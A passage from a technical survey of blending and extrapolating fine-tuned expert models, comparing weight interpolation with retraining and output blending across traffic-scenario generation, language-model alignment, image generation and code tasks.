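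Like the reward curves between SAGE's experts, these sweeps can't show whether a model off the line between the experts would do better, for instance by writing both fewer slow programs and fewer wrong ones.

### Setting the dial for a chosen result

Users usually care about a result, such as a 20% collision rate, rather than λ itself. Linear interpolation between SAGE's three measured settings gives a rough estimate of the λ needed for each driver. A 20% collision rate would need a λ of about 0.05 for the replayed car, 0.43 for IDM and 0.71 for the trained driver. The rule-based expert stays just below 20% even at the highest setting. Each driver therefore needs its own calibration.

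In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) control traits such as flattery by changing a language model's internal signals while it writes, rather than by blending experts. To reach a requested score, they first measure the trait at several strengths of this change and fit a curve that never falls (isotonic regression). They then choose the smallest strength at which the curve reaches that score, and check the result on questions they did not use to fit the curve.

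With Qwen3-8B, requests for flattery scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, counting only the targets that the fitted curves could reach, which were 14 to 22 of 28 depending on the model. The calibration didn't carry over between traits. After further training of the Qwen controller, a score of 60 needed a strength of 1.22 for evil but only 0.61 for making things up. Jin and colleagues also remeasure the curve whenever they retrain the controller.

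A fitted curve that never falls smooths out small dips caused by noise, but it can also hide a real reversal. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) deals with this by calibrating only the range where the measured score moves in one direction and reporting the rest separately. Its dial scales a preference vector that makes a strong language model imitate a weaker one, so it uses a single expert without an opposing one.

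*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) gives conditions under which a dial should keep moving in one direction. It blends a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length first. The main assumptions are that the reasoning model is at least as likely to be right on every question, and that a blend's chance of success stays close to the straight line between the two:

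$$p_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,p_0 + \lambda\,p_1 + \delta_\lambda, \qquad |\delta_\lambda| \le \delta_{\max}$$

If δ is always zero, accuracy never falls as λ increases. Otherwise, the limit on δ guarantees an increase in accuracy only when λ rises by more than 2δ_max/(p₁ − p₀), because one setting could lie δ_max above the line and the next δ_max below it.

The same arithmetic applies to SAGE's collision rates. At the middle setting, the replayed car's rate is 4.2 points above the straight line and the trained driver's is 6.2 points below it. If those were the largest deviations, steps of more than 0.14 for the replayed car and 0.71 for the trained driver would be guaranteed to increase collisions. Smaller steps may also increase them, but the tester would have to measure their effect. The first assumption can fail too, as it appears to in the code study, where blends with similar overall solve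 rates solve different problems.

Calibration takes more measurements when there are more experts. *SLIM* (2026) tests a fixed set of blends to find the proportions that give the highest average score, rather than a requested score. With three experts, its simpler design needs six blends: each expert alone and each pair mixed equally. With eight experts, that design needs 36 blends and a finer one needs 120.

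Sometimes the user can choose λ without measuring a full curve. In *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) blended two experts that simulate physical systems such as flowing liquids, one trained at a low value of some physical quantity and the other at a high value. If the experts were trained at viscosities of 1 and 3, for example, the user would set λ to 0.75 for a liquid with a viscosity of 2.5. When the quantity is unknown, they try several values of λ on the first few moments of a recorded flow and keep the value whose blend best predicts them.

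Aggressive driving, unlike viscosity, has no physical scale, but a tester could still try several settings on a sample of scenes with each new driver, though the sample would have to be fairly large. With 50 scenes and a true collision rate of 20%, the measured rate would typically be off by almost 6 points, more than twice the difference between the trained driver's rates at settings of 0 and 0.5.

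## Comparisons with retraining and with other ways of blending

Several studies have compared blends directly with models trained for the same mix of goals.

### Two training runs against many

Rame and colleagues compared blends of two experts, each trained on one reward, with separate models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. The tasks included summarization, image captioning, image generation and controlling a simulated walking robot. For three tasks, they drew a full front for each method and measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

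| Task | Rewards | Area, blends | Area, retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | completeness, factuality | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | completeness, factuality | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | two measures of word overlap | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Retraining did better than blending by about 8% on news, blending did better by 1% on Reddit posts, and the two tied on captions. In image generation, the blends gave a better Pareto front than retraining. Blends with λ at 0.1 and 0.2 scored higher than the first expert on the reward that expert was trained for.

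Blending also needs far fewer training runs. Rame and colleagues imagined users with every possible mix of the two rewards and gave each user either the best of 11 blends or the best of M retrained models. Retraining matched blending only when M was well above two.

These results are weaker evidence about opposed experts, because many of the reward pairs conflicted only mildly. In several text tasks, for example, both rewards scored whether an answer was adequate. The walking robot task came closest to a real conflict, with one expert rewarded for speed alone and the other for speed minus a penalty on forceful movements. In that task, a model retrained with half the penalty did slightly better than the blends.

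### Merging neighbours on a helpfulness dial

Tsoi and Dönmez ran a closer test on a 7-billion-weight language model, Alpaca, using pairs of answers that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models with a version of DPO for two goals, called MODPO. Let w be the weight on helpfulness, y_w the more helpful of two answers and y_l the less helpful one. The loss is −log σ(z), with

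$$z = \frac{1}{w}\left(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\right)$$

Here d is the difference of log-ratios from the DPO loss, and m is how much more harmless y_w is than y_l, according to a separate reward model. The derivation uses the same step as DPO. At the optimum for the mixed reward, β times the log-ratio equals w times the helpfulness reward plus 1−w times the harmlessness reward, up to a constant. Solving for the helpfulness reward gives z.

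When w = 0.5 and the more helpful answer is also more harmful (m = −2), z starts at 2 and the loss at 0.13, so training pushes only weakly towards that answer. If the more helpful answer is instead safer (m = 2), the loss starts at 2.13 and the push towards it is about seven times as strong.

Tsoi and Dönmez trained six models, at w = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They tried to approximate the weights in between without further training, either by using the nearest trained model or by merging the two neighbouring models in equal parts. For comparison, they trained a model directly at each target weight. Two automatic scorers rated the answers. In the table, the first number in each cell is helpfulness (higher is better) and the second is harm (lower is better).

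| Target w | Trained directly | Merge | Lower neighbour | Upper neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −0.90 / −0.29 | −2.24 / −2.37 | 0.99 / 2.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 1.41 / 4.37 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 2.42 / 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 3.51 / 8.09 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 4.47 / 9.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 5.09 / 10.86 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.80 / 11.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 6.81 / 12.42 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 8.48 / 13.20 |

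Excluding w = 0.5, the merge differed from the directly trained model by an average of 1.11 points of helpfulness and 1.18 of harm. The nearest of the six models differed by 1.06 and 2.32. With only three trained models, at 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest differed by 2.01 and 2.79. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that merging covers the range with little compute but doesn't reliably reproduce direct training. They advise training a model at the target weight when its exact behaviour matters.

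However, these gaps are distances, so they don't show which model is better, and some of them favour the method that needs less compute. At w = 0.3, the merge is both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained for that weight. At 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, one of the existing neighbours beats the directly trained model on both scores.

With direct training too, raising the weight on helpfulness doesn't always raise helpfulness. Helpfulness drops from 4.47 to 3.54 between the models trained at weights of 0.6 and 0.7, and from 5.80 to 4.75 between 0.8 and 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, so random variation between runs could explain these drops. Several runs at the same weight would show how much retrained models usually differ. Without those runs, we can't tell how much of the gap between the merged and retrained models is due to merging.

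Linear mode connectivity, as defined earlier, requires the merge to score at least as well as the average of its neighbours on both goals. The merge scores worse on both at w = 0.3, where the neighbours average 1.71 for helpfulness and 3.96 for harm, and very slightly worse on both at w = 0.7.

The way they merged may contribute to this shortfall. The models are low-rank corrections BA to shared weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez describe averaging them tensor by tensor. Taken literally, that means averaging the Bs and the As separately, which differs from averaging the products by

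$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_u - B_l)(A_u - A_l)$$

where u and l mark the upper and lower neighbours. The error is small when the neighbours are alike, and Tsoi and Dönmez merged only models whose weights on helpfulness differed by 0.2. SAGE's experts, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on danger, are four times as far apart on that scale.

### Which goals conflict enough

Tsoi and Dönmez also asked when a dial is useful. Before training, they measured how often two goals preferred different answers from the same pair (the conflict rate). They also had the reference model write answers and measured the correlation between those answers' scores on the two goals. Then they trained models at five or six weights and counted how many improved on the reference model for both goals. Helpfulness was always the first goal.

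| Second goal | Labels from | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | people | 3% | 0.98 | all |
| Coherence | people | 7% | 0.91 | all |
| Complexity | people | 20% | 0.10 | two of five |
| Longer answers | people | 23% | −0.16 | one of six |
| Shorter answers | people | 77% | 0.16 | none |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 16% | 0.88 | none |
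| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | 0.85 | none |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | 0.81 | none |

In the human-labelled data, the two measurements predicted the outcome fairly well. One model can be both helpful and correct, but there is a trade-off between helpfulness and brevity. With the least weight on helpfulness, answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 for helpfulness. At a weight of 0.8, they averaged 217 words and scored 0.696.

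The predictions failed on the data labelled by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The goals in that data looked compatible, but every trained model got worse on the second goal. Many of these models had started to give long, repetitive answers, averaging up to 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, honesty and instruction-following improved along with helpfulness at every weight, but truthfulness still fell.

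Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text, and someone who saw only the first set of scores would have built a blending control for goals that may not need one. The same scorer rated both sets of answers, though, and may just be penalizing repetition. Tsoi and Dönmez say an independent judge would have to settle that.

Calculating the conflict rate for driving also takes little compute. A developer could take SAGE's candidate paths for each scene and count the pairs in which the more dangerous path is also less realistic.

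### SAGE and three retrained generators

Nie and colleagues trained three more generators on fixed mixes of danger and realism, and tested them against the car that replays its recorded path. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the reward for a user who weights danger and realism equally, which is half the adversarial reward minus half the sum of the two realism penalties.

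| Generator | Collisions | Adversarial reward | Behaviour penalty | Motion penalty | Even-preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, halfway | 50.41% | 2.523 | 0.483 | 2.064 | −0.01 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76.15% | 4.121 | 1.429 | 2.479 | 0.11 |
| Retrained, danger to realism 3:7 | 50.68% | 2.592 | 0.444 | 2.071 | 0.04 |
| Retrained, 5:5 | 57.99% | 3.047 | 0.553 | 2.167 | 0.16 |
| Retrained, 7:3 | 66.67% | 3.508 | 0.786 | 2.396 | 0.16 |

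The generator retrained at equal weights caused collisions in 28 more scenes, out of about 369, than SAGE's halfway setting did. If the runs were independent, two equally dangerous generators would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in 25. The retrained generator's paths were also a little less realistic, so it traded some realism for more collisions rather than improving on both goals.

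The generator retrained at 3:7 is a more direct comparison because it caused almost exactly as many collisions as SAGE's halfway setting. Its behaviour penalty was 8% lower than SAGE's, and its motion penalty was about the same. At this level of danger, blending was slightly less realistic than retraining.

By the even-preference reward, a user who cares equally about both goals would do better with SAGE at its most aggressive setting than at the halfway point. Retraining at equal weights beats the halfway setting by 0.18 but the aggressive one by only 0.06, so choosing the wrong setting loses more reward (0.12) than using SAGE at the better setting instead of retraining. A blend between the two settings might close the remaining gap. SAGE's users would therefore need to calibrate the setting, whereas in Rame and colleagues' captioning test, setting λ equal to the user's weight was close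 to the best choice.

Nie and colleagues label the table of retrained generators with a weight of 1 on danger and 0 on realism. If they also used those weights to choose among each generator's candidate paths, the comparison may be unfair, because the retrained generators had help in causing collisions that SAGE's halfway setting didn't have. Using the same rule to choose paths for every generator would remove this doubt.

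### Blending weights or blending predictions

Nie and colleagues plotted realism against danger for weight blending and for the two forms of output blending described earlier. Weight blending had the best realism at every level of danger.

The rival methods had disadvantages that have little to do with where the blending happens. As Nie and colleagues describe it, the version that blends destination scores goes straight to the highest-scoring destination, besides losing the experts' driving. SAGE's weight blend proposes many paths and then picks one aimed at the car under test. If the researchers kept that difference in the comparison, some of SAGE's lead came from this selection step.

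A stronger baseline would pool the paths from both experts, have each expert assign every path a probability, and rank the paths by the geometric blend of the two probabilities. This would preserve how the experts drive and allow the same final choice.

Lu and colleagues got the opposite result with images. They compared CGG, which combines the predictions of several models at each step, with merging model weights. They used both methods to combine five preferences in the image generator SDXL and scored the results on 500 prompts. PickScore and ImageReward predict which images people will like. Safety is the share of images that pass a detector for sexual content. Redness is calculated from pixel colours, and realness measures whether an image looks more like a photograph than an anime drawing.

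| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Safety | Redness | Realness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 22.114 | 0.857 | 95.8% | 5.912 | 3.504 |
| Merged weights | 22.183 | 1.149 | 93.7% | 6.503 | 2.368 |
| CGG | 22.475 | 1.210 | 97.4% | 5.938 | 4.117 |

CGG improved on the pretrained model on all five measures, while the merge fell below it on safety and realness. Some of CGG's gains were small. The rise in safety was eight images out of 500, and only three in a second run on another machine. In that second run, CGG beat the pretrained model on 79% of prompts for ImageReward and 73% for PickScore, but on only 55% for redness and 53% for realness.

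The merge used in this test was also an extreme one. Lu and colleagues added all five preference vectors to the pretrained weights at full strength:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + s\sum_{i=1}^{5}(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref}}), \qquad s = 1$$

With s = 0.2 this formula gives the plain average of the five models, and with s = 1 it goes well beyond the average. Lu and colleagues tried smaller values of s on the first 200 prompts.

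| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Safety | Redness | Realness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, s = 0.2 | 22.467 | 1.043 | 92.3% | 5.755 | 3.630 |
| Merge, s = 0.5 | 22.562 | 1.174 | 92.1% | 5.921 | 3.370 |
| Merge, s = 1 | 22.132 | 1.131 | 92.8% | 6.478 | 2.233 |
| CGG | 22.593 | 1.148 | 94.0% | 6.444 | 2.577 |

On these prompts, the merge at s = 0.5 beats CGG on ImageReward and realness and nearly ties it on PickScore. CGG leads by about two points in safety, or four images, and has a clear lead in redness.

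CGG's realness score is oddly different in the smaller test. It is 2.577 on the 200 prompts and 4.117 on all 500, while the scores of the full-strength merge barely change. CGG must therefore have averaged about 5.1 on the other 300 prompts. A second run on all 500 gave 3.816, so the full-set figures seem more reliable than the subset figures. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which makes the comparison at smaller values of s hard to trust, whichever method it favors.

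CGG also used models that the merge did not. It subtracted a model trained on images with less red for redness and a public anime model for realness, while the merge only added the favoured models. One of those, trained for safety, drifts strongly towards anime and scores only 0.232 for realness by itself. Subtracting the anime model's weights from the merge would have made the comparison fairer, and might have restored much of the realness that the merge lost.

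No model in this test was trained for all five preferences together, so the test can't show how much either method loses compared with retraining. A smaller experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. They steered SDXL with two copies of the model, one trained on preferred images and one on rejected ones, as cPGD does. This scored 22.43 on PickScore, against 22.41 for a model trained with DPO.

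Lu and colleagues also separated blending from choosing, which SAGE's experiments don't do. They used CGG for blending, to make images redder, and FK Steering for choosing, to raise PickScore. FK Steering generates several images at once and repeatedly keeps the most promising ones according to a reward.

| Method | PickScore | Redness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 22.11 | 5.91 |
| Choosing only | 22.21 | 5.61 |
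| Blending only | 21.85 | 6.80 |
| Both | 22.26 | 7.02 |

Each method alone improved its own target and worsened the other, but using them together improved both targets by more than either method did alone. If the same is true for driving, both of SAGE's uses of the preference may be necessary.

### Why the winners differ

The number of experts probably matters. Suppose five preference vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Adding them at full strength moves the weights √5, or about 2.2, times as far from the reference model as any one expert went. Averaging them keeps the weights close to the reference model but gives each trait only a fifth of its strength, compared with half in an even blend of two experts. CGG also adds its directions at full strength, but each one comes from an intact network.

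SAGE's two experts differ only in their reward weights, whereas the models in CGG's test all descend from SDXL but were trained by different developers, on different data and by different methods. Two of them, the photographic and anime models, are public releases with their own aims. The averaged weights therefore mix many changes unrelated to the five preferences.

Equal coefficients don't give pairs equal influence. Lu and colleagues found that the size of the push each pair gave during generation averaged 26.3 for the safety pair and 4.7 for the ImageReward pair, although both had a coefficient of 1. They didn't tune the five pairs' coefficients for CGG or for the merge, so tuning either method could change the ranking.

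Output blending did better than weight blending in tests by Rame and colleagues on captions and in Diffusion Blend's tests on images. SAGE found the opposite, but it compared weight blending with weak versions of output blending. Weight blending still has a strong practical case in driving, because it takes less computation to run and a simulator that trains a driving system needs many scenes.

### Training the experts for the blend

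In Bone Soups, Xie and colleagues extend training on mixed rewards to any number of goals. With n goals, each expert puts a weight β on its main goal and divides the remaining 1−β equally among the others. These weights form the columns of a matrix B. A user with preference weights μ then needs mixing coefficients that satisfy

$$B\lambda = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = B^{-1}\mu$$

This picks the blend in which the experts' training weights average to the user's weights. For two goals, it gives the same formula for λ as the model of two round hills in the mathematics section.

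For example, take three goals and β = 0.6, so that each expert gives its own goal a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The solution is then λᵢ = (μᵢ − 0.2)/0.4. A user who wants weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) gets coefficients of (0, 0.75, 0.25). The first expert drops out because the other two already give its goal a weight of 0.2. A user who wants (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) gets (−0.25, 1, 0.25). A coefficient is negative, and the formula extrapolates, whenever a user gives a goal less weight than every expert does.

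Xie and colleagues tested Bone Soups on long-form question answering, helpful-assistant tasks and summarising Reddit posts, using eight rewards in all. They report better Pareto fronts and better control than earlier methods that merge experts trained on single rewards. Those methods usually set λ equal to μ, so Bone Soups changes both the experts and the rule for mixing them. Testing single-reward experts with a tuned λ would show how much of the gain comes from training on mixed rewards. That training is the more demanding change because each expert needs every reward during training.

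The same question is open for SAGE, because Nie and colleagues' ablations don't include a pair of experts with one trained only on danger and the other only on realism.

*Merge and Guide*, a later method from the same group, uses a second blended model, which requires some of the extra computation at test time that weight blending avoids.

### One model that takes the preference as an input

A developer can also do without experts and train one network that receives the user's preference along with the context. At each training step, the software draws a preference w at random, gives it to the network as a number or as words in the prompt, and scores the output with the matching mix of rewards. Apart from the usual penalty for drift, training maximises

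$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,w)}\left[(1-w)R_0(y) + wR_1(y)\right]$$

The user then types in a value of w, and the weights θ stay the same. Tsoi and Dönmez cite Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method that puts the balance between goals in a language model's prompt.

A conditioned network is trained directly at intermediate settings such as w = 0.5, whereas a blend at λ = 0.5 works only if the weights between the experts happen to produce a good model. The conditioned network also suits a service with many users because it can process requests with different preferences together, while weight blending needs a separate merged copy for each setting in use.

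In exchange, the developer must have all the rewards before training starts. Adding a third goal means retraining the network, while a collection of experts needs only one more expert. Existing public models can't be used as they can with CGG. The network also has to fit the whole range of behaviour into one set of weights, and it may learn to ignore w if it can earn a decent reward from the context alone.

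Xie and colleagues argue that changing a model's weights often gives more reliable control than changing its prompt. The story-style experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since asking a chat model for a sentiment score of 0.5 had little effect. But nobody had trained that model to respond to such numbers, so this was a poor test of conditioning.

Rame and colleagues wrote in 2023 that earlier methods for training a single network for all preferences did no better than retraining separately for each preference, and sometimes did worse. Those methods were built for academic benchmarks, mostly in control and games, so their results are weak evidence about large language models or traffic generators, which have far more capacity and start from extensive pretraining.

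SAGE would make a good test case. A fair baseline would be a single DenseTNT model that takes μ as an extra input and trains on the same scenes and rewards for as many steps as the two experts combined. Both systems would then choose among their candidate paths by the same rule, at the same values of μ, on scenes that neither saw in training.

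## Experiments that push past the experts

Most of the experiments so far kept λ between 0 and 1. But a tester may want harsher traffic than SAGE's aggressive expert generates, and a developer may want a model with less of some fault than either expert has. Both need to extrapolate, either by extending the line between the two experts or by adding more of one expert's preference vector. Nie and colleagues tried both methods and got very different results.

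### Extending the line and adding a vector

Write Δ_adv and Δ_real for the preference vectors of SAGE's aggressive and realistic experts. The blending formula then becomes

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{adv}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\text{real}}$$

At λ = 1.5, the weights are θ_ref + 1.5Δ_adv − 0.5Δ_real. The extended line therefore subtracts half of what the realistic expert learned.

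Nie and colleagues' alternative is to start from an existing model, such as an expert or a blend, and add multiples of the preference vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{ext}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \phi_{\text{adv}}\,\Delta_{\text{adv}} + \phi_{\text{real}}\,\Delta_{\text{real}}$$

Starting from the aggressive expert with φ_adv = 0.5 and φ_real = 0 gives θ_ref + 1.5Δ_adv, which subtracts nothing.

The difference matters because the experts learn some of the same things. Both of SAGE's experts learn to prefer paths that pass the map check, for example. Let c be the average of the two preference vectors and d half the difference between them:

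$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{adv}} + \Delta_{\text{real}}), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{adv}} - \Delta_{\text{real}})$$

Then Δ_adv = c + d and Δ_real = c − d. Substituting these into the blending formula gives θ_ref + c + (2λ−1)d, so moving along the extended line changes only the amount of d. Adding φ times the aggressive vector to the aggressive expert gives θ_ref + (1+φ)c + (1+φ)d, which amplifies both c and d.

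| Model | Amount of the shared part, c | Amount of the difference, d |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive expert | 1 | 1 |
| Extended line, λ = 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Aggressive expert plus half its own vector | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Even blend plus half of each vector | 2 | 0 |

In the toy model from the first section, c is (0.2, 0) and d is (0.4, −0.2). At λ = 1.5 the weights are (1.0, 2.0) + (0.2, 0) + 2 × (0.4, −0.2), which equals (2.0, 1.6), as before.

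If the part the two experts share is a useful skill, adding a vector may strengthen it. If fine-tuning damaged both experts in the same way, adding a vector makes that damage worse, while extending the line between them leaves it unchanged.

Extending the line between the experts doesn't necessarily move the weights further from the reference model than adding half of the aggressive expert's preference vector to that expert. Suppose the two preference vectors have equal length and are 60° apart. At λ = 1.5, the extended line ends 1.32 times as far from the reference model as either expert, while adding the half vector ends 1.5 times as far. The extended line goes further only if the angle is more than about 80°. SAGE's angle is somewhere between 0° and 90°, so it could be above or below that threshold.

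### What each operation rewards

Geometric output blending, covered earlier, gives a rough idea of what the two operations aim for. If the experts are exact optima with the same drift penalty, a blend at λ is the optimum for (1−λ)R₀ + λR₁, including when λ is above 1. For SAGE's two rewards, λ = 1.5 gives

$$1.5\,(0.9R_{\text{adv}} - 0.1P_{\text{real}}) - 0.5\,(0.1R_{\text{adv}} - 0.9P_{\text{real}}) = 1.3R_{\text{adv}} + 0.3P_{\text{real}}$$

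The realism penalty now has a plus sign, so violent and implausible motion raises the score. The sign changes at λ = 1.125, which is also where the round-hill model reaches the peak for danger alone.

The equivalent of adding half the aggressive vector is to multiply the expert's probabilities by the square root of their ratio to the reference model's. This gives

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1.5\,(0.9R_{\text{adv}} - 0.1P_{\text{real}})}{\beta}\right)$$

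which is the optimum for the expert's original reward with a weaker drift penalty. Realism still counts in its favour, at a ninth of the weight of danger. Adding a vector therefore pursues the same goal harder, while extending the line far enough changes the goal. This is exact only for ideal experts and whole outputs, and weight blending may depart from it a good deal.

The loose and strict code experts give a different result because both rewards are highest for the same programs. The table shows the same formula applied to them, with λ = 0 for the loose expert.

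| Program | Loose reward | Strict reward | Reward at λ = −0.5 | Reward at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the short tests but is too slow for the long ones | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fails a short test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1 at every λ. Past the strict expert, a slow program gets a lower reward than a wrong one, so the formula would predict fewer slow programs and more wrong ones. The formula is only a guide here, because Zheng and colleagues trained without the drift penalty it assumes.

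### How far the extended line holds

Zheng and colleagues found the pattern expected from the rewards. With their 32-billion-parameter model and the Python tool, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5. Over this range, resource-limit failures fell steadily and correctness failures rose steadily, with no visible break at either expert. With λ set past the strict expert, the model produced fewer slow programs than any of the models they had trained.

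At more extreme values of λ, the trade-off continued, but more of the output was unreadable, which lowered the solve rate. In most of these failures, the model ran out of tokens before it finished a program. The decline began at different points in different settings. The trend was clearest for the model working in a full computer terminal, while the model that only reasoned gave more scattered results and got worse sooner. The 7-billion-parameter model had a narrower stable range, and below λ = −1 most of its failures were due to unreadable output.

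The solve rate stays flat past the experts, as it does between them, but the model solves different problems at different values of λ. It solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every λ, 28.5% at none and 47.2% at only some values. Neighbouring settings shared more than 80% of their solved problems, but settings at opposite ends shared only about 55%. In the earlier comparison at equal numbers of attempts, a pool of five models solved 3.3% more than the best single model with 250 attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues chose that pool using the same problems they scored it on, which favours it. When they tested an already chosen pool on a newer set of problems, it helped only with many attempts and submissions.

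Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis extended the lines between their style experts in both directions. For many styles, the score kept changing predictably until λ reached about −1 or 2. Beyond that, the score changed erratically and perplexity rose sharply, from around 5 between the experts to more than 7. They suspect the text had become too poor for the style scores to mean much, and they used only interpolation in their later experiments.

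A steady style score is weak evidence that the style kept getting stronger, because the classifiers' scores flatten near 0 and 1. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is better evidence that the models still worked, because it doesn't depend on the style classifiers.

SAGE's extended line did much worse. Nie and colleagues report that preference rewards dropped sharply outside the range from 0 to 1 and the models quickly became unstable. When they added multiples of the preference vectors instead, behaviour changed in a controlled way. On their plot of danger against realism, some of these models were both more dangerous and less heavily penalised than the blends on the original front. Their tables include no extrapolated models, so there are no collision rates to compare with the aggressive expert's 76%.

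| Experts | Training method | Stable range of the extended line | What happened outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Preference pairs | About 0 to 1 | Rewards dropped sharply |
| Style, Llama 2 | Example texts, low-rank corrections | About −1 to 2 | Perplexity rose, scores became erratic |
| Code, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | At least −0.5 to 1.5 | Models ran out of tokens |
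| Code, 7 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | Narrower | Unreadable output, especially below −1 |

### Why the studies disagree

The rewards may explain part of the clash. SAGE's extended line moves towards models that favour implausible motion, which both experts' rewards penalise. The rewards could therefore fall even if the network followed the extrapolation exactly. In the code study, every setting still favours a fast, correct program, so the solve rate is less likely to fall.

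The three studies also define failure differently. A network that drives more and more wildly would look broken if judged by SAGE's rewards, but a language model that becomes extremely polite could still predict Wikipedia articles well. Nie and colleagues could learn more by measuring what share of extrapolated paths pass the map check and what share no real car could drive. If both shares stayed near the experts' levels while the rewards fell, the drop would reflect a changed goal rather than a damaged network.

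Another difference is how far training moved the experts. The scale of λ depends on the distance between them, so λ = 1.5 is a larger step when the experts are farther apart. SAGE and the code study both used the optimiser AdamW, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps therefore gives a crude ceiling on a weight's total movement. For SAGE that is 0.00001 × 74,000, or 0.74. For the 32-billion-parameter code models that only reasoned or used Python, it is 0.00000014 × 8,000, or about 0.001. Actual movements are usually far smaller, and the two networks' weights may differ in scale, but SAGE's experts had much more room to separate.

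Model size may also matter. The stable range was wider for the larger code model, and DenseTNT is far smaller than any of the language models. But the two code models also came from different developers and had different preliminary training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

SAGE's two operations may also have differed less than the plots suggest. Because λ = 1.5 doubles d, it should be compared with adding the whole aggressive vector rather than half of it, but adding the whole vector also doubles c. A test that fixed either the amount of d or the distance from the reference model would show whether subtracting the realistic vector causes the trouble.

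### The gradient argument

Nie and colleagues explain why adding a vector could help by comparing it with training. They credit the argument to earlier work on model extrapolation. Training repeatedly moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest. To a first approximation, the preference vector is therefore a multiple of that gradient:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} \approx \eta\,\nabla R_{\text{adv-pref}}(\theta)$$

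Here η is an effective step size for the whole training run, and R_adv-pref is the aggressive expert's training reward. Adding φ_advΔ_adv + φ_realΔ_real then resembles one more large training step on the combined reward φ_adv R_adv-pref + φ_real R_real-pref. Nie and colleagues suggest that this step could move a blend from a local optimum, where no small change improves the reward, to a better trade-off.

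The approximation requires the gradient to stay about the same throughout training and beyond. At the peak of a reward the gradient is zero, so moving an expert there further in any direction won't increase its reward. The argument for extrapolation is therefore in tension with SAGE's main theorem, which assumes that each expert is at the peak of its own reward. Extrapolation is more promising when training stopped early.

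For example, suppose a model has a single weight x and its reward is −½(x−1)², with the reference model at x = 0. If training stopped at x = 0.5, adding the preference vector once more (φ = 1) reaches the peak at x = 1, and the model remains better than the expert until φ reaches 2. If training reached x = 0.9, the peak is at φ = 0.11, and any φ above 0.22 makes the model worse than the expert.

This could also account for the models that scored better on both danger and realism. If SAGE's experts hadn't finished learning what their two rewards have in common, amplifying c would improve both scores. More training would then probably help too, so amplifying c would be a way to finish training with little compute and not necessarily a source of more extreme scenes. Nie and colleagues could test this by training the experts for longer and comparing the results.

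On the extended line, the same approximation gives a step along the gradient of the aggressive reward minus a step along the gradient of the realistic reward. So even where the approximation is accurate, it gives no reason to expect the outputs to stay realistic.

### Extrapolating a training run

Studies that predict where a single training run is heading test the gradient argument more directly, because their predictions can be compared with the results of ordinary training. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training. In their main run, the line explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. For supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the typical figure was about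 40%.

They then took the weights at two training steps and extended the line between them:

$$W(t') = W(t_0) + \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,\big(W(t_1) - W(t_0)\big)$$

If t₀ is the start of training, this adds more of a single preference vector. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose and then fell as the extrapolation distance increased. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, it peaked at an extrapolated step of around 900, three times as far as training had gone.

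Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in the estimated slope, whose effect grows in proportion to the distance. If a weight at step 300 is off its long-run trend by 0.001, the prediction for step 900 is off by 0.003.

Opposed experts have the same problem. Suppose random accidents of training push each expert off course by the same typical amount, independently of the other. The typical error of a blend is then that amount times

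$$\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2}$$

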